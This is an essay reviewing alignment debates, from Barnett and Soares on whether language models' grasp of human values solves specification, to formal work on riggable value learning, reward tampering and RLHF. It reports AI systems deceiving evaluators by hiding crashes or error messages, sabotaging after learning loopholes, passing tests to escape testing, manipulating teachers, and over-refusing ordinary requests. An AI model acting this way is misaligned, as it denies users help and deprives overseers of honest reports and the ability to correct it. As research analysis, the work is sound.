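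Commenters also disputed whether GPT-4's judgement helps with alignment. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that a short piece of code can tell a machine to ask GPT-4 what is good, but an equally short piece could tell it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Nobody thinks that this solves part of the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow all of its reasoning. Another commenter noted that better models make every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. The improvement matters only if human values become easier to specify relative to the other goals that training might produce.

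Soares thought that choosing something worth optimising for was less than 20% of the problem, and that Barnett had misdescribed even this part. A model may know that you should call an ambulance if a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but Soares thought the hard part was finding concepts that would still give good results when a very powerful machine pursued them. Small errors in a model's picture of human thinking could then lead to very different outcomes.

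Barnett asked for something that people could do but models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would propose an indirect goal, such as whatever people would want if they had thought longer. This is one of the few concrete forecasts in the exchange, but Soares considered it only loosely related to the ability they were arguing about.

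### Checking the early texts

Soares's 2015 paper supports both sides. In the introduction, he wrote that it is "not sufficient" to build a system intelligent enough to understand human intentions, because its designers must also build it to pursue them. He compared this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and do not conclude that contraception is wrong. In 2023 he quoted a similar sentence and attributed it to the paper's abstract. The abstract that MIRI released in January 2015 does not contain it, but the introduction shows that he already held the view before GPT-4.

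The paper also supports the line Barnett quoted from it, that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task". Soares imagined a machine that keeps asking its operators what they care about. It spends a week on wind patterns and another on differences in elevation, and the programmers lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking figures need to have brains. The question that matters is obvious to people but might not be to the machine. He added that a machine with a good enough model of people might already contain the answer, and that the hard part would be getting it to use this information correctly.

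Soares's proposed remedy was to mark part of the machine's model of the world as "the operator", write explicit rules for extracting that person's preferences, and use the results to rate outcomes. He considered this critical in the long run but hard to make progress on soon. Anyone can now ask a language model whether people care more about brains or breezes. Extracting an answer to ordinary questions became far easier than Soares expected, and the evidence supports Barnett on this point.

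It is less clear whether language models have solved the deeper problem behind Soares's caution, which he called ontology identification. Suppose programmers teach a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then learns nuclear physics, and its new model of the world contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but not atoms as basic objects. Unless it can work out that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom, it may conclude that no diamond exists and have no basis for preferring any likely outcome to another. A language model can describe a diamond in either vocabulary, which is encouraging. But people have mostly tested such models by asking questions, and Soares worried about a machine that acts on the definition while its model of the world changes.

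In the paper, Soares also suggested that how good the machine's judgement has to be depends on the goal. He thought a system that does what its operators mean might be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but might not be enough for goals the operators don't yet understand themselves, such as what they would want with more knowledge and more time to think. So he already had his stricter 2023 standard in 2015, but applied it only to the second kind of goal.

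Other MIRI documents treated specification as more than a small part of the problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named specifying the right kind of objective function as one of two major technical obstacles. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) made value specification one of three strands in MIRI's research agenda, although it spent about two pages on it and about five on the design of highly reliable agents. Barnett also relied on MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky introduced the difficulty of alignment with a fable about programmers who choose the wrong utility function.

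Soares used a similar fable in a 2017 talk, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Soares gave the broom a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Mickey's real preferences would also include something like −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. Leaving these out is a failure of specification, as Barnett says. But Soares also described a second fault, which better values alone would not remove. A broom that is already 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will keep fetching water to become slightly surer.

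In a footnote to the same talk, he called it plausible that people could build a system able to learn the concept of value. He worried more that nobody knew how to give a highly capable system "any particular goal", even one as modest as putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. These remarks support MIRI's account of what it found hardest. Yet he also rejected telling a machine to follow a moral precept in ordinary language, because safety-critical software needs precision, and developers now do very nearly that. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay on how the problem has changed, describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model produces its own training data guided by a short list of principles in plain English.

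Part of the disagreement comes from a change in what "caring" means. Barnett points out that the genie in Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, and ignores only what they meant by it. Bensinger had argued that the programmers could not just tell the machine to become friendly, because they would have to turn that sentence into code. His genie therefore fails because its programmers specified the wrong goal. In the later debate, "not caring" more often means that training has produced a goal other than the one developers specified. Using the word in both senses can make the early texts look more consistent with the present than they are.

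Some critics have also read too much into these texts. *alignment is proven tractable* claims that much, if not all, of the earlier thinking about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey human values to a computer, but Soares had discussed how a machine might learn them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on catastrophic failures, takes up the objection that a clever machine would know what people meant, and answers, "Yes, it knows". A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, part of an earlier forum dispute, attributed the same view to Yudkowsky, explaining that a machine told to make people happy would understand their protests against being drugged, but that this would not change its goal.

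### The order in which abilities arrived

The early writers made a clearer mistake about timing. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that people "cannot postpone" the value-loading problem until an AI can easily understand their intentions, because by then it might also be able to think about its own situation and would resist attempts to change its goals. Language models could understand people's intentions well before they had any serious power to resist. GPT-4 could follow an ordinary request and explain why it mattered while its developers could still retrain it as they wished.

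Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected machines to use language this well before they could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. If machines understand language early, people have years to experiment with using that ability to help train a safe machine, which they could not do if it arrived at the last moment. The assumption that it would arrive late was wrong, and probably explains why the early papers put so much effort into schemes for extracting preferences and so little into asking for them.

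Barnett's criticism has since become harsher. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office, they argued, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

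The reply is fair in that friendly behaviour must count as some evidence. But the 2015 paper was more falsifiable than the reply suggests, because it made a claim about extracting preferences that the behaviour of later models contradicted for ordinary questions. Barnett and his co-authors also have a stake in the dispute, because they published the essay through their own company, Mechanize, to answer people who say its work will destroy the world.

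### Dragan's account of how the worry changed

Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley researchers who developed CIRL, has described the same shift. By October 2024 she had worked on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind for almost a year. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalled that nine or ten years earlier she had worried that a robot told to clean up a room would find a carefully built house of cards and not know that people wanted it left alone. At Berkeley, Rohin Shah had worked on how a robot might infer this just from the fact that the cards were still standing.

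She said that anyone can now put the question to Gemini, Google's language model, and "Gemini knows". Her new worry was that training may optimise something other than what people want, even when the model can describe what they want. The human ratings behind a reward model do not contain everything the language model has learned. If raters like a few emoji, for instance, the reward model may favour emoji everywhere. The language model could presumably explain why this is annoying, but its explanation is not part of the reward.

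This is close to what Soares anticipated in 2015, when he wrote that the machine might have the information and the designers might not know how to make the machine use it. Barnett also quotes Soares's impression that people had expected a machine to work out what humans value, and had thought the hard part would be making it care. Dragan's testimony qualifies that recollection, because at least one leading value learning researcher had worried about whether a machine would understand human values. Dragan worked at Berkeley, not at MIRI, so this does not show that Yudkowsky or Soares shared her fear.

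Dragan argued that a model's understanding of what people want could make the remaining problem worse. Suppose training gives a coding model the goal of getting as many code changes as possible into use. If the model thought people wanted this, it would have no reason to hide what it was doing, and they could correct it. But if it knew they didn't, it could pursue the goal better by hiding its actions. Her argument depends on the model becoming a coherent planner whose goal matches the flawed reward. That is a large assumption, and Alex Turner has argued that reward need not become a model's goal.

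The obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan called this promising but showed why it was not yet reliable. She gave the example of asking a model whether it would be acceptable to make people merely believe they were happy if really improving their lives was very costly. When the prompt asked for yes or no and then an explanation, the model answered no, because the happiness would be fake. When the prompt asked only for yes or no, it answered yes. She said that changing the wording could reveal similar problems in other moral reasoning tasks.

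One example cannot show how often this happens, and people also change their answers when a question changes form. But the example does weaken Barnett's second premise. He needed a function that gives each outcome one value, whether or not the question asks for an explanation. An optimiser connected to a model whose answers change with the wording could also search for wording that produced a favourable answer. When an audience member asked, Dragan said she had no idea what current models did and did not know about human values, though she thought they were improving.

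Developers had been training models on the models' own judgements since Constitutional AI appeared in 2022, so they had begun to use this knowledge by the time of her talk. *alignment is proven tractable* describes two later results that bear on how deeply this knowledge affects behaviour. When researchers trained a model narrowly to write insecure code, it also became unpleasant and misaligned on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks later sabotaged and deceived. Models that had been told exploiting loopholes was acceptable also exploited them, but did not go on to do either.

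These experiments suggest that a model's understanding of right and wrong can influence what it learns from a reward, even when developers are not optimising that understanding. They do not measure how accurately a model judges human values. The early theory usually treated knowledge and goals as separate components, so it offered little insight into this kind of effect. The same understanding that helps a model generalise from good examples also made it behave worse after training on bad ones.

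### Everyday failures the theorists left out

Another charge is that the theorists overlooked the faults people encountered in chatbots. Soares's paper discusses machines that resist correction, lose track of what their concepts refer to, or learn the wrong lesson from examples. The five challenges that Leike and colleagues listed in 2018 are equally general. A reader of either would not have expected assistants to invent facts, refuse harmless requests, or ignore their safety training when given a cleverly worded prompt.

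The charge is weakest for invented facts. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. The theorists did not foresee this because they were not thinking about systems that begin by imitating text from the internet. But feedback can also reward made-up facts, since raters may prefer a convincing answer when, as Dragan noted, they don't know the facts. The 2016 warning about raters who cannot properly inspect the work covers that part of the problem.

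Excessive refusal has less precedent in the early theory. If raters penalize harmful answers heavily and unhelpful ones lightly, a model can score well by declining anything that resembles a dangerous request. The theorists mostly feared a machine that would pursue its task too aggressively, and many of their proposals aimed to make it more cautious. The drawbacks of too much caution became obvious only when millions of people wanted help with ordinary tasks.

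Jailbreaks, prompts that undo training, work because fine-tuning often leaves the old abilities in place. A commenter on Barnett's essay observed that a model's reply to a borderline request may depend largely on whether its first word is "Here" or "Sorry", and that jailbreaks show it can still produce either answer. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a trained system might fail in unfamiliar situations, but they described situations that a system meets by chance. With jailbreaks, many users deliberately search for words that will make it fail.

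Yudkowsky defends such gaps by arguing that the steps on the way to advanced AI are harder to predict than where it ends up. This is reasonable, but a theory that describes only the end cannot be credited with predicting the steps, and it gives engineers little help with current systems. Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing those in later versions.

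That is a fair description of how developers reduced many everyday faults, and the early theory contributed little to that work. But *alignment is proven tractable* calls the results "incredibly brittle", even though it is broadly optimistic. It argues that chatbots were the easiest case because most forget a conversation when it ends, so they only have to behave well until then.

### Telling "knows" from "is guided by"

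Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from asking models questions. To find out whether a model is guided by what it has learned about human preferences, researchers have to compare its answers with its actions. They could ask it whether an assistant should delete a customer's records to make a failing test pass, then give it a task in which deleting the records is the quickest way to pass. If it answers no and then deletes them, it can identify what people want but is not guided by it, at least in that case.

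Agreement between answers and actions is harder to interpret, because training may have produced a good habit that does not depend on knowing what people want. Researchers could test for this by changing the facts. If someone tells Dragan's robot that the house of cards is left over from a party and the owner wants it gone, a robot guided by the owner's wishes will clear the cards away, while one that has only learned to leave card houses alone will not touch them. The test needs many such changes, including unfamiliar ones, because a model could also have learned the most common exceptions.

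A harder test puts the knowledge and the reward in conflict. Researchers could reward a model for filling its answers with emoji and check during training whether it still judges that readers dislike them. If its judgement stays the same while its emoji use rises, the reward is controlling its behaviour. In the loophole experiments, which come close to this test, the models cheated even though they knew cheating was unwelcome, but that knowledge did affect what they did afterwards.

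Even a full set of such tests would leave room for doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about people raises a similar difficulty for inferring a model's values from its actions. As a practical standard, a commenter in the 2023 debate said that a model able to withstand jailbreaks without separate filters on its input or output would change their mind. Soares had described a more serious obstacle in 2015. A system that knows its operators are watching and disapprove of its goals may pass every test to get out of the testing environment. To rule that out, researchers would need either situations that the model cannot recognise as tests or a way to look inside the network and identify which of its knowledge is producing its actions.

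## Does a value learner gain by influencing its teacher?

Theorists worried that a system might change what its operators told it, as well as hide its goals by behaving well only while they watched. A machine that takes its goals from people, and can predict and affect their answers, might score better by steering them towards an easily achieved goal. Stuart Armstrong thought IRL and CIRL were both vulnerable to this. Paul Christiano thought a sensibly designed learner would gain nothing from doing it. How much of the early theory applies to RLHF depends on which kinds of learner each of them was right about.

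### Cake or death

Armstrong set out the problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). His agent does not know which of several utility functions is the correct one, so it weights each by the probability that it is correct. It then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

Here e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, and C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The programmers' answers are part of the world, so they change the weights.

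In his example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, the agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it has worked out that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. Otherwise it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and score half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, the same agent would go to great lengths to be told that cake was right.

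Armstrong listed some ways an agent could get the desired answer. It could question people when they were tired, phrase its questions ambiguously, or choose whom to ask. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

A simpler design error, judging later actions by present values, also makes an agent avoid questions. Suppose the agent has no idea which answer it will get. If it judges its later actions by the values it will hold when it acts, asking is worth 2, the average of one cake and three deaths. If it judges them by its present values, which are divided between cake and death, asking is worth only 1, and it again prefers not to ask. Christiano described the same error in an essay on Arbital. In his example, a delivery robot is 60% sure that a parcel should go to the user's home and 40% sure that it should go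 to the office. The robot will go out of its way to avoid the restaurant where the user is having lunch, because a correction would make it do something that its current estimate rates as worse.

Armstrong proposed a condition, conservation of expected ethics, to rule out the more sophisticated failure. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. The agent may expect to learn something, but it can't expect its probabilities to shift in a particular direction. The condition is modeled on a rule for ordinary beliefs. If someone knows that tomorrow's evidence will make them more confident of rain, they should be more confident today.

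This condition was too weak. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of cake and death is easy (three units) and which is hard (one unit), and a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard one is right. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the agent meets the condition. But hearing the message would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid the source. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He did not know how to build an agent that met this stricter condition and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

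His fallback was to compensate the agent for changes to its utility function. When the agent switches from utility u to utility v, it adds a constant that exactly cancels what it expects to gain or lose by switching. It then has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now.

### The exchange of September 2016

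The following year, Armstrong argued that CIRL had the same weakness, because it lacks the account of human irrationality that he thought a value learner needs. If a CIRL agent models the person as perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate them, it can force them to confirm that some easy reward is the right one. Adding more models would not help, in his view, because the agent would manipulate the choice between them too. He gave the example of a person on a glass balcony who believes they are safe but reacts as if they were in danger. A learner needs a concept for such reactions to separate preferences from errors, but an agent with a stake in the answer could use the same concept to dismiss inconvenient preferences as errors.

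Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of CIRL that would do this. He doubted that anyone could write one down without its looking silly, because an ordinary Bayesian learner treats a person's values as a hidden fact and their words as evidence of it. Its expected future estimate then equals its present estimate whatever it does, which makes the estimate a martingale. This requires only that the values not be "causally downstream" of the AI's actions, for instance because they were settled before it first acted. He said that most people working on value learning made this assumption.

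Armstrong answered that "that kind of causal downstreaming is not easy" and that most proposals for value learning violated the assumption. He was "pretty sure" that approval-based methods, which train a system on people's approval of its actions, violated it too. "Causal downstreaming" is ambiguous here, because Christiano's condition was that values should not be downstream. The term is more useful as a name for the failure, in which what a system treats as human preferences is an effect of its own actions.

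Christiano then tried to construct the failure himself. Suppose designers wrongly assume that people's statements about their preferences are always true, and the AI can easily make someone say that they like death. If the AI takes the statement as evidence, it must have failed to recognise that it caused the statement, so it has no reason to use its influence. He could find only two exceptions. Designers might write a rule that goes directly from observations to values, without a model of how values produce those observations, or they might write a model in which the AI's actions cause the person's values. He didn't think people would do either.

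This argument assumes that values exist from the start, which not everyone accepts. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a later post by Armstrong, one participant argued that narrow values, such as wanting to stay in control of one's AI systems, plausibly exist when the system is switched on. The participant added that views about the distant future may form only after long reflection, so the system may have nothing to discover at first. Another replied that such views are already implicit in how a person's brain works. Armstrong said in the same discussion that CIRL was free of the problem in principle but not in practice. None of this yet accounts for a system that lastingly changes what people want.

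### Taylor's heroin example

Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's 2016 paper on advanced machine learning systems, made the dispute precise with an example where an AI could give someone heroin. The AI starts with a 40% probability that the person likes heroin. Afterwards the person says whether they like it, and the AI assumes these reports are right 80% of the time. A dose is worth +5 to someone who likes heroin and −5 to someone who doesn't. Giving no dose is worth 0.

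An AI that plans with this one model values the dose at 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so it doesn't give it. It expects to learn just as much from the person's report whether or not it gives the dose. It also wrongly predicts that a dosed person will probably say they dislike heroin. This mistake protects the person, because the AI sees no way to get a favourable report.

Taylor then wrote down the design she thought Armstrong had in mind. It uses one model to interpret reports and a separate, accurate one to predict them. Suppose the predictor is certain that a dosed person will report liking heroin. The interpreter still assumes that reports are 80% reliable, so after a favourable report it would calculate

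P(likes | says yes) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

The dose now scores 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about +2.3, so the AI administers it, though it has learned nothing about the person. It predicted a report that it would misread, and counted the misreading as a benefit.

Taylor called this design inconsistent with the literature on IRL and CIRL, and knew of nobody who had recommended it. Christiano also found it strange. If the interpreting model is good enough to reveal values, the AI could also use it to predict behaviour, and if it is bad, adding a second model will not fix it.

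Armstrong objected that he meant a different design, in which the interpreter assumes people always choose what is best for them. If an accurate predictor predicts that a person who has been given heroin will take more, this interpreter infers that people like heroin when someone has forced it on them. The predictor and the interpreter need not contradict each other, because any behaviour looks rational under some sufficiently complicated set of preferences. In another of his examples, someone holds a gun to a person's head and orders them to say they are perfectly happy. A sensible model would infer that the person is lying, while a model that assumes people are always rational would infer that they love being threatened in this way.

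In Armstrong's version, the AI is already sure that people like heroin once they have been given it, so dosing them does not shift its estimate. It manipulates people because it has misunderstood them, and it believes it is helping them. Christiano's argument about incentives is correct here but does not prevent the manipulation. But the example needs one more assumption than Armstrong gave it. Taking a second dose shows only what a person prefers after the first. If they refused the first, an AI that assumes they are rational should count the refusal as evidence against giving it, unless it can explain the refusal away.

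Christiano was right about learners that treat values as a fixed unknown and use one model for everything, but Armstrong was right that a learner with a bad model of human behaviour can still end up manipulating people. They were partly discussing different faults, and fixing one does little to fix the other.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned the argument into definitions. Their agent takes an action, makes an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The full record is its history, h. A learning process ρ is any rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability once the history is complete. The average reward function that a history leads to is therefore

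e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. For an unriggable process one can also define e partway through, after m steps, and it satisfies the martingale condition for every action a, where o is the next observation:

E[e(h_m a o) | h_m, a] = e(h_m)

In Taylor's example, the AI with one model assigns probability 0.44 to a favourable report, which would raise its estimate to 0.73, and 0.56 to an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 0.14. Its expected estimate is therefore 0.40, the same as its current estimate. With the separate predictor, the expected estimate after a dose is 0.73, so the AI can raise its expected estimate by giving the drug.

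Uninfluenceable is a stricter property. It requires a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The history then matters only as evidence about facts that the agent didn't create.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrated this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, it learns the same answer from either one, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the child instead thinks all four combinations of answers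 are equally likely, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

Being unriggable is therefore not always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goals, so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

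The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour. An agent with an unriggable process will never choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice if one replaces the reward functions it is learning with suitable others.

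A reader of Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a good example, in which an agent can either give someone heroin or ask first. Its designers have made asking worth 2 points more than not asking under every reward function. If the agent gives the heroin without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a reward function that scores giving at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt one that scores giving at −1 and asking at 1. The agent compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin without asking, even though asking scores higher under both reward functions.

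Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, with the money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared a standard agent with one whose learning process they had made uninfluenceable.

| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the correct reward | Score of the uninfluenceable agent |
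|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks over to hear an answer it could already predict, because its rule counts only answers it has received. In the second, it avoids an answer it could predict. Nobody programmed either behavior. Both follow from doing what a parent says, a rule that sounds harmless.

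Other sensible rules can fail. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain account of the paper, Armstrong imagined two guards, one truthful and one a liar, who know whether people prefer cake or death. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process, though a poor one. Working out which guard is truthful and then asking that one is riggable, even though it sounds better. An agent that expects an inconvenient answer can put off becoming certain which guard is truthful, or use the delay to take control of that guard.

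### Asking what people would have said

The 2020 paper's remedy is to base the reward on an answer that the agent had no chance to affect. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward they wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written. If the person will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward instead. If the goal is the reward the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent again gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because a forged note carries no information about what the person would have written.

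To apply this generally, designers pick a harmless default policy. The agent then works out which reward function the learning process would have reached if the agent had followed that policy. In the grid experiment, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the agent treated her answer as correct. When it could predict that answer, it didn't need to ask.

For this remedy to work, the agent needs a reliable way to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never arose. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to give up the ongoing corrections that the Atari agents needed and decide much more in advance.

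A critic of the paper pointed out a more basic limit. Suppose the learning process always concludes that the goal is to make the teacher smile as much as possible. The agent can't influence that conclusion, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from manipulating what it learns, but the agent can still gain by manipulating the teacher if the learned goal depends on the teacher's state of mind.

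### Finding incentives in causal diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues separated these two dangers in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (first released in 2019, revised in 2021). They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decisions, the state of the world, and its rewards. However capable an agent becomes, it can gain by changing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain.

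"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" defines reward function tampering as an agent's interference with the rule that computes its reward, including tampering with the feedback that trains the rule. In the paper's example, people want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. The agent can visit a user who will correct the mistake, or step on tiles that alter the reward function directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

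One possible fix is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. If the agent anticipates a change in its goals, it will avoid the user, keep the faulty function, and collect rocks. But an agent that plans as if its goals will never change has no reason to avoid the user, and in the example it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Another approach is to have the agent treat the user's true preferences as a hidden quantity and the feedback as evidence about them, as CIRL does. Everitt and colleagues showed that such an agent can gain from influencing feedback only by making it more informative, provided the feedback affects the world only through the agent, doesn't enter the reward, and carries no information about how the world works. This is close to a proof of Christiano's position. But making feedback more informative isn't always benign, since an agent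 might forcibly interrogate someone to find out what they want.

The same analysis also supports Armstrong. The agent never observes the true preferences, so it can't learn from data how feedback depends on them. The designer has to supply that link, and a formula for how a reasonable person behaves doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. Everitt illustrated the danger in an earlier post, *CIRL wireheading*. In its example, a CIRL agent has two possible states and misperceives the supervisor's actions in one of them. The supervisor tries to leave that state, but the agent sees an action that means "stay", concludes that the supervisor likes the state, and remains there. The agent doesn't set out to corrupt its evidence, and Christiano's argument doesn't exclude this kind of accident.

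Everitt and Hutter had already proposed a formal remedy in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), four months before Armstrong and Christiano's exchange. Their agent used the reward signal to learn a utility function, and a constraint based on the agent's own beliefs removed its incentive to corrupt that signal.

The second danger in the 2021 paper is that an agent leaves the reward function alone but feeds it false information, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The paper describes two defences. Designers can base the reward on the agent's whole history, which would include taping up the pictures, or on the agent's beliefs about the world, which may still be correct despite the pictures. The second defence works only if designers can read those beliefs accurately.

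### When a perfect assistant hides things

An assistant that shares a person's fixed goal can still have reasons to influence that person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends CIRL to cases where neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. It shows that even the best possible assistant would sometimes choose to let the human see less, for three reasons.

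If a user is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which will work, the assistant does best to hide the others, unless it can tell the user what it knows. An assistant may also disguise options to learn from the user's choice. It could make two similar computers look different to find out which kind the user prefers, but it doesn't need to if the user can state the preference.

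The third reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The worse is worth 0, and the better is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. The user is "noisily expert", like the human in many IRL models, and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the noise level that Emmons and colleagues chose, the expected value of the user's choice is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

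These results narrow Christiano's conclusion. A well-designed learner may have no reason to bias what it learns about people's values, but it can still have reasons to control what people see. Some of those reasons are good, and most people would be glad of the summary. So an assistant's withholding information is not enough to show that its goals are wrong.

### Applying the theory to RLHF

None of the people in the 2016 exchange was discussing a modern language assistant, so what their arguments imply for RLHF has to be inferred. The formula that turns ratings into rewards allows for random errors by raters but has no term for an answer's effect on their judgement. If raters prefer an answer because it conceals a failure, the reward model learns to score such answers higher.

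This resembles the hand-written update rule that Christiano thought nobody would use. The match is imperfect because the formula models how ratings arise from underlying scores, but the policy does not use that model to predict what raters will say. Real raters supply the ratings, and the formula interprets them. RLHF therefore separates producing the reports from interpreting them, which is the split that Taylor and Christiano found so odd. Armstrong's suspicion of approval-based methods was reasonable. In 2017, Christiano was the first author of the paper that made one of these methods practical.

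Christiano's other argument, that an agent unaware of its influence won't try to use it, doesn't apply to RLHF either. It holds for an agent that chooses actions by consulting a model, but an RLHF policy can learn to sway raters without planning to, as the simulated robot did when it learned to block the camera's view with its hand.

How much a learner can influence its teachers depends on when developers collect the ratings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers new ones during training. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that an agent cannot influence a reward function that designers trained in advance and then froze. Armstrong's central fear, that a learner will push its teachers towards an easier goal, therefore cannot come true while the policy trains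 against a frozen reward model.

The policy can still gain from mistakes the raters have already made. Suppose that on tasks where the program crashed, raters preferred a report that left out the crash to an honest one 60% of the time. The reward model would then score the misleading report about 0.41 points higher. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty would multiply the relative odds of the misleading report by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The raters' modest preference would shift the policy strongly toward leaving out crashes, although the policy has never influenced a rater.

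*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, analyses this failure mathematically. In its simplified example, an agent works in a computer terminal and the evaluator sees only a log. Under some conditions RLHF favours an agent that suppresses error messages, so the evaluator overestimates its work. If the evaluator is too sceptical, training can instead favour an agent that fills the log with unnecessary detail to prove it did the job. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with an ideal assistant, which in a similar example turns logging back on so that the user can see whether an installation failed. They also cite two experimental studies from 2024 in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

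The defences from the 2021 paper have rough equivalents here. When raters see every command an agent ran, and not just its closing summary, they base the reward on its history. This prevents some deceptions but gives raters much more to read. Basing the reward on what the model believes would require developers to read its internal states reliably.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model lets the policy influence it again, which freezing had prevented. The policy's answers affect the raters, their ratings train the next reward model, and that model determines later rewards. If raters gradually came to expect less after reading fluent but shallow answers, the next reward model would reward such answers more highly. A process of this kind is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition.

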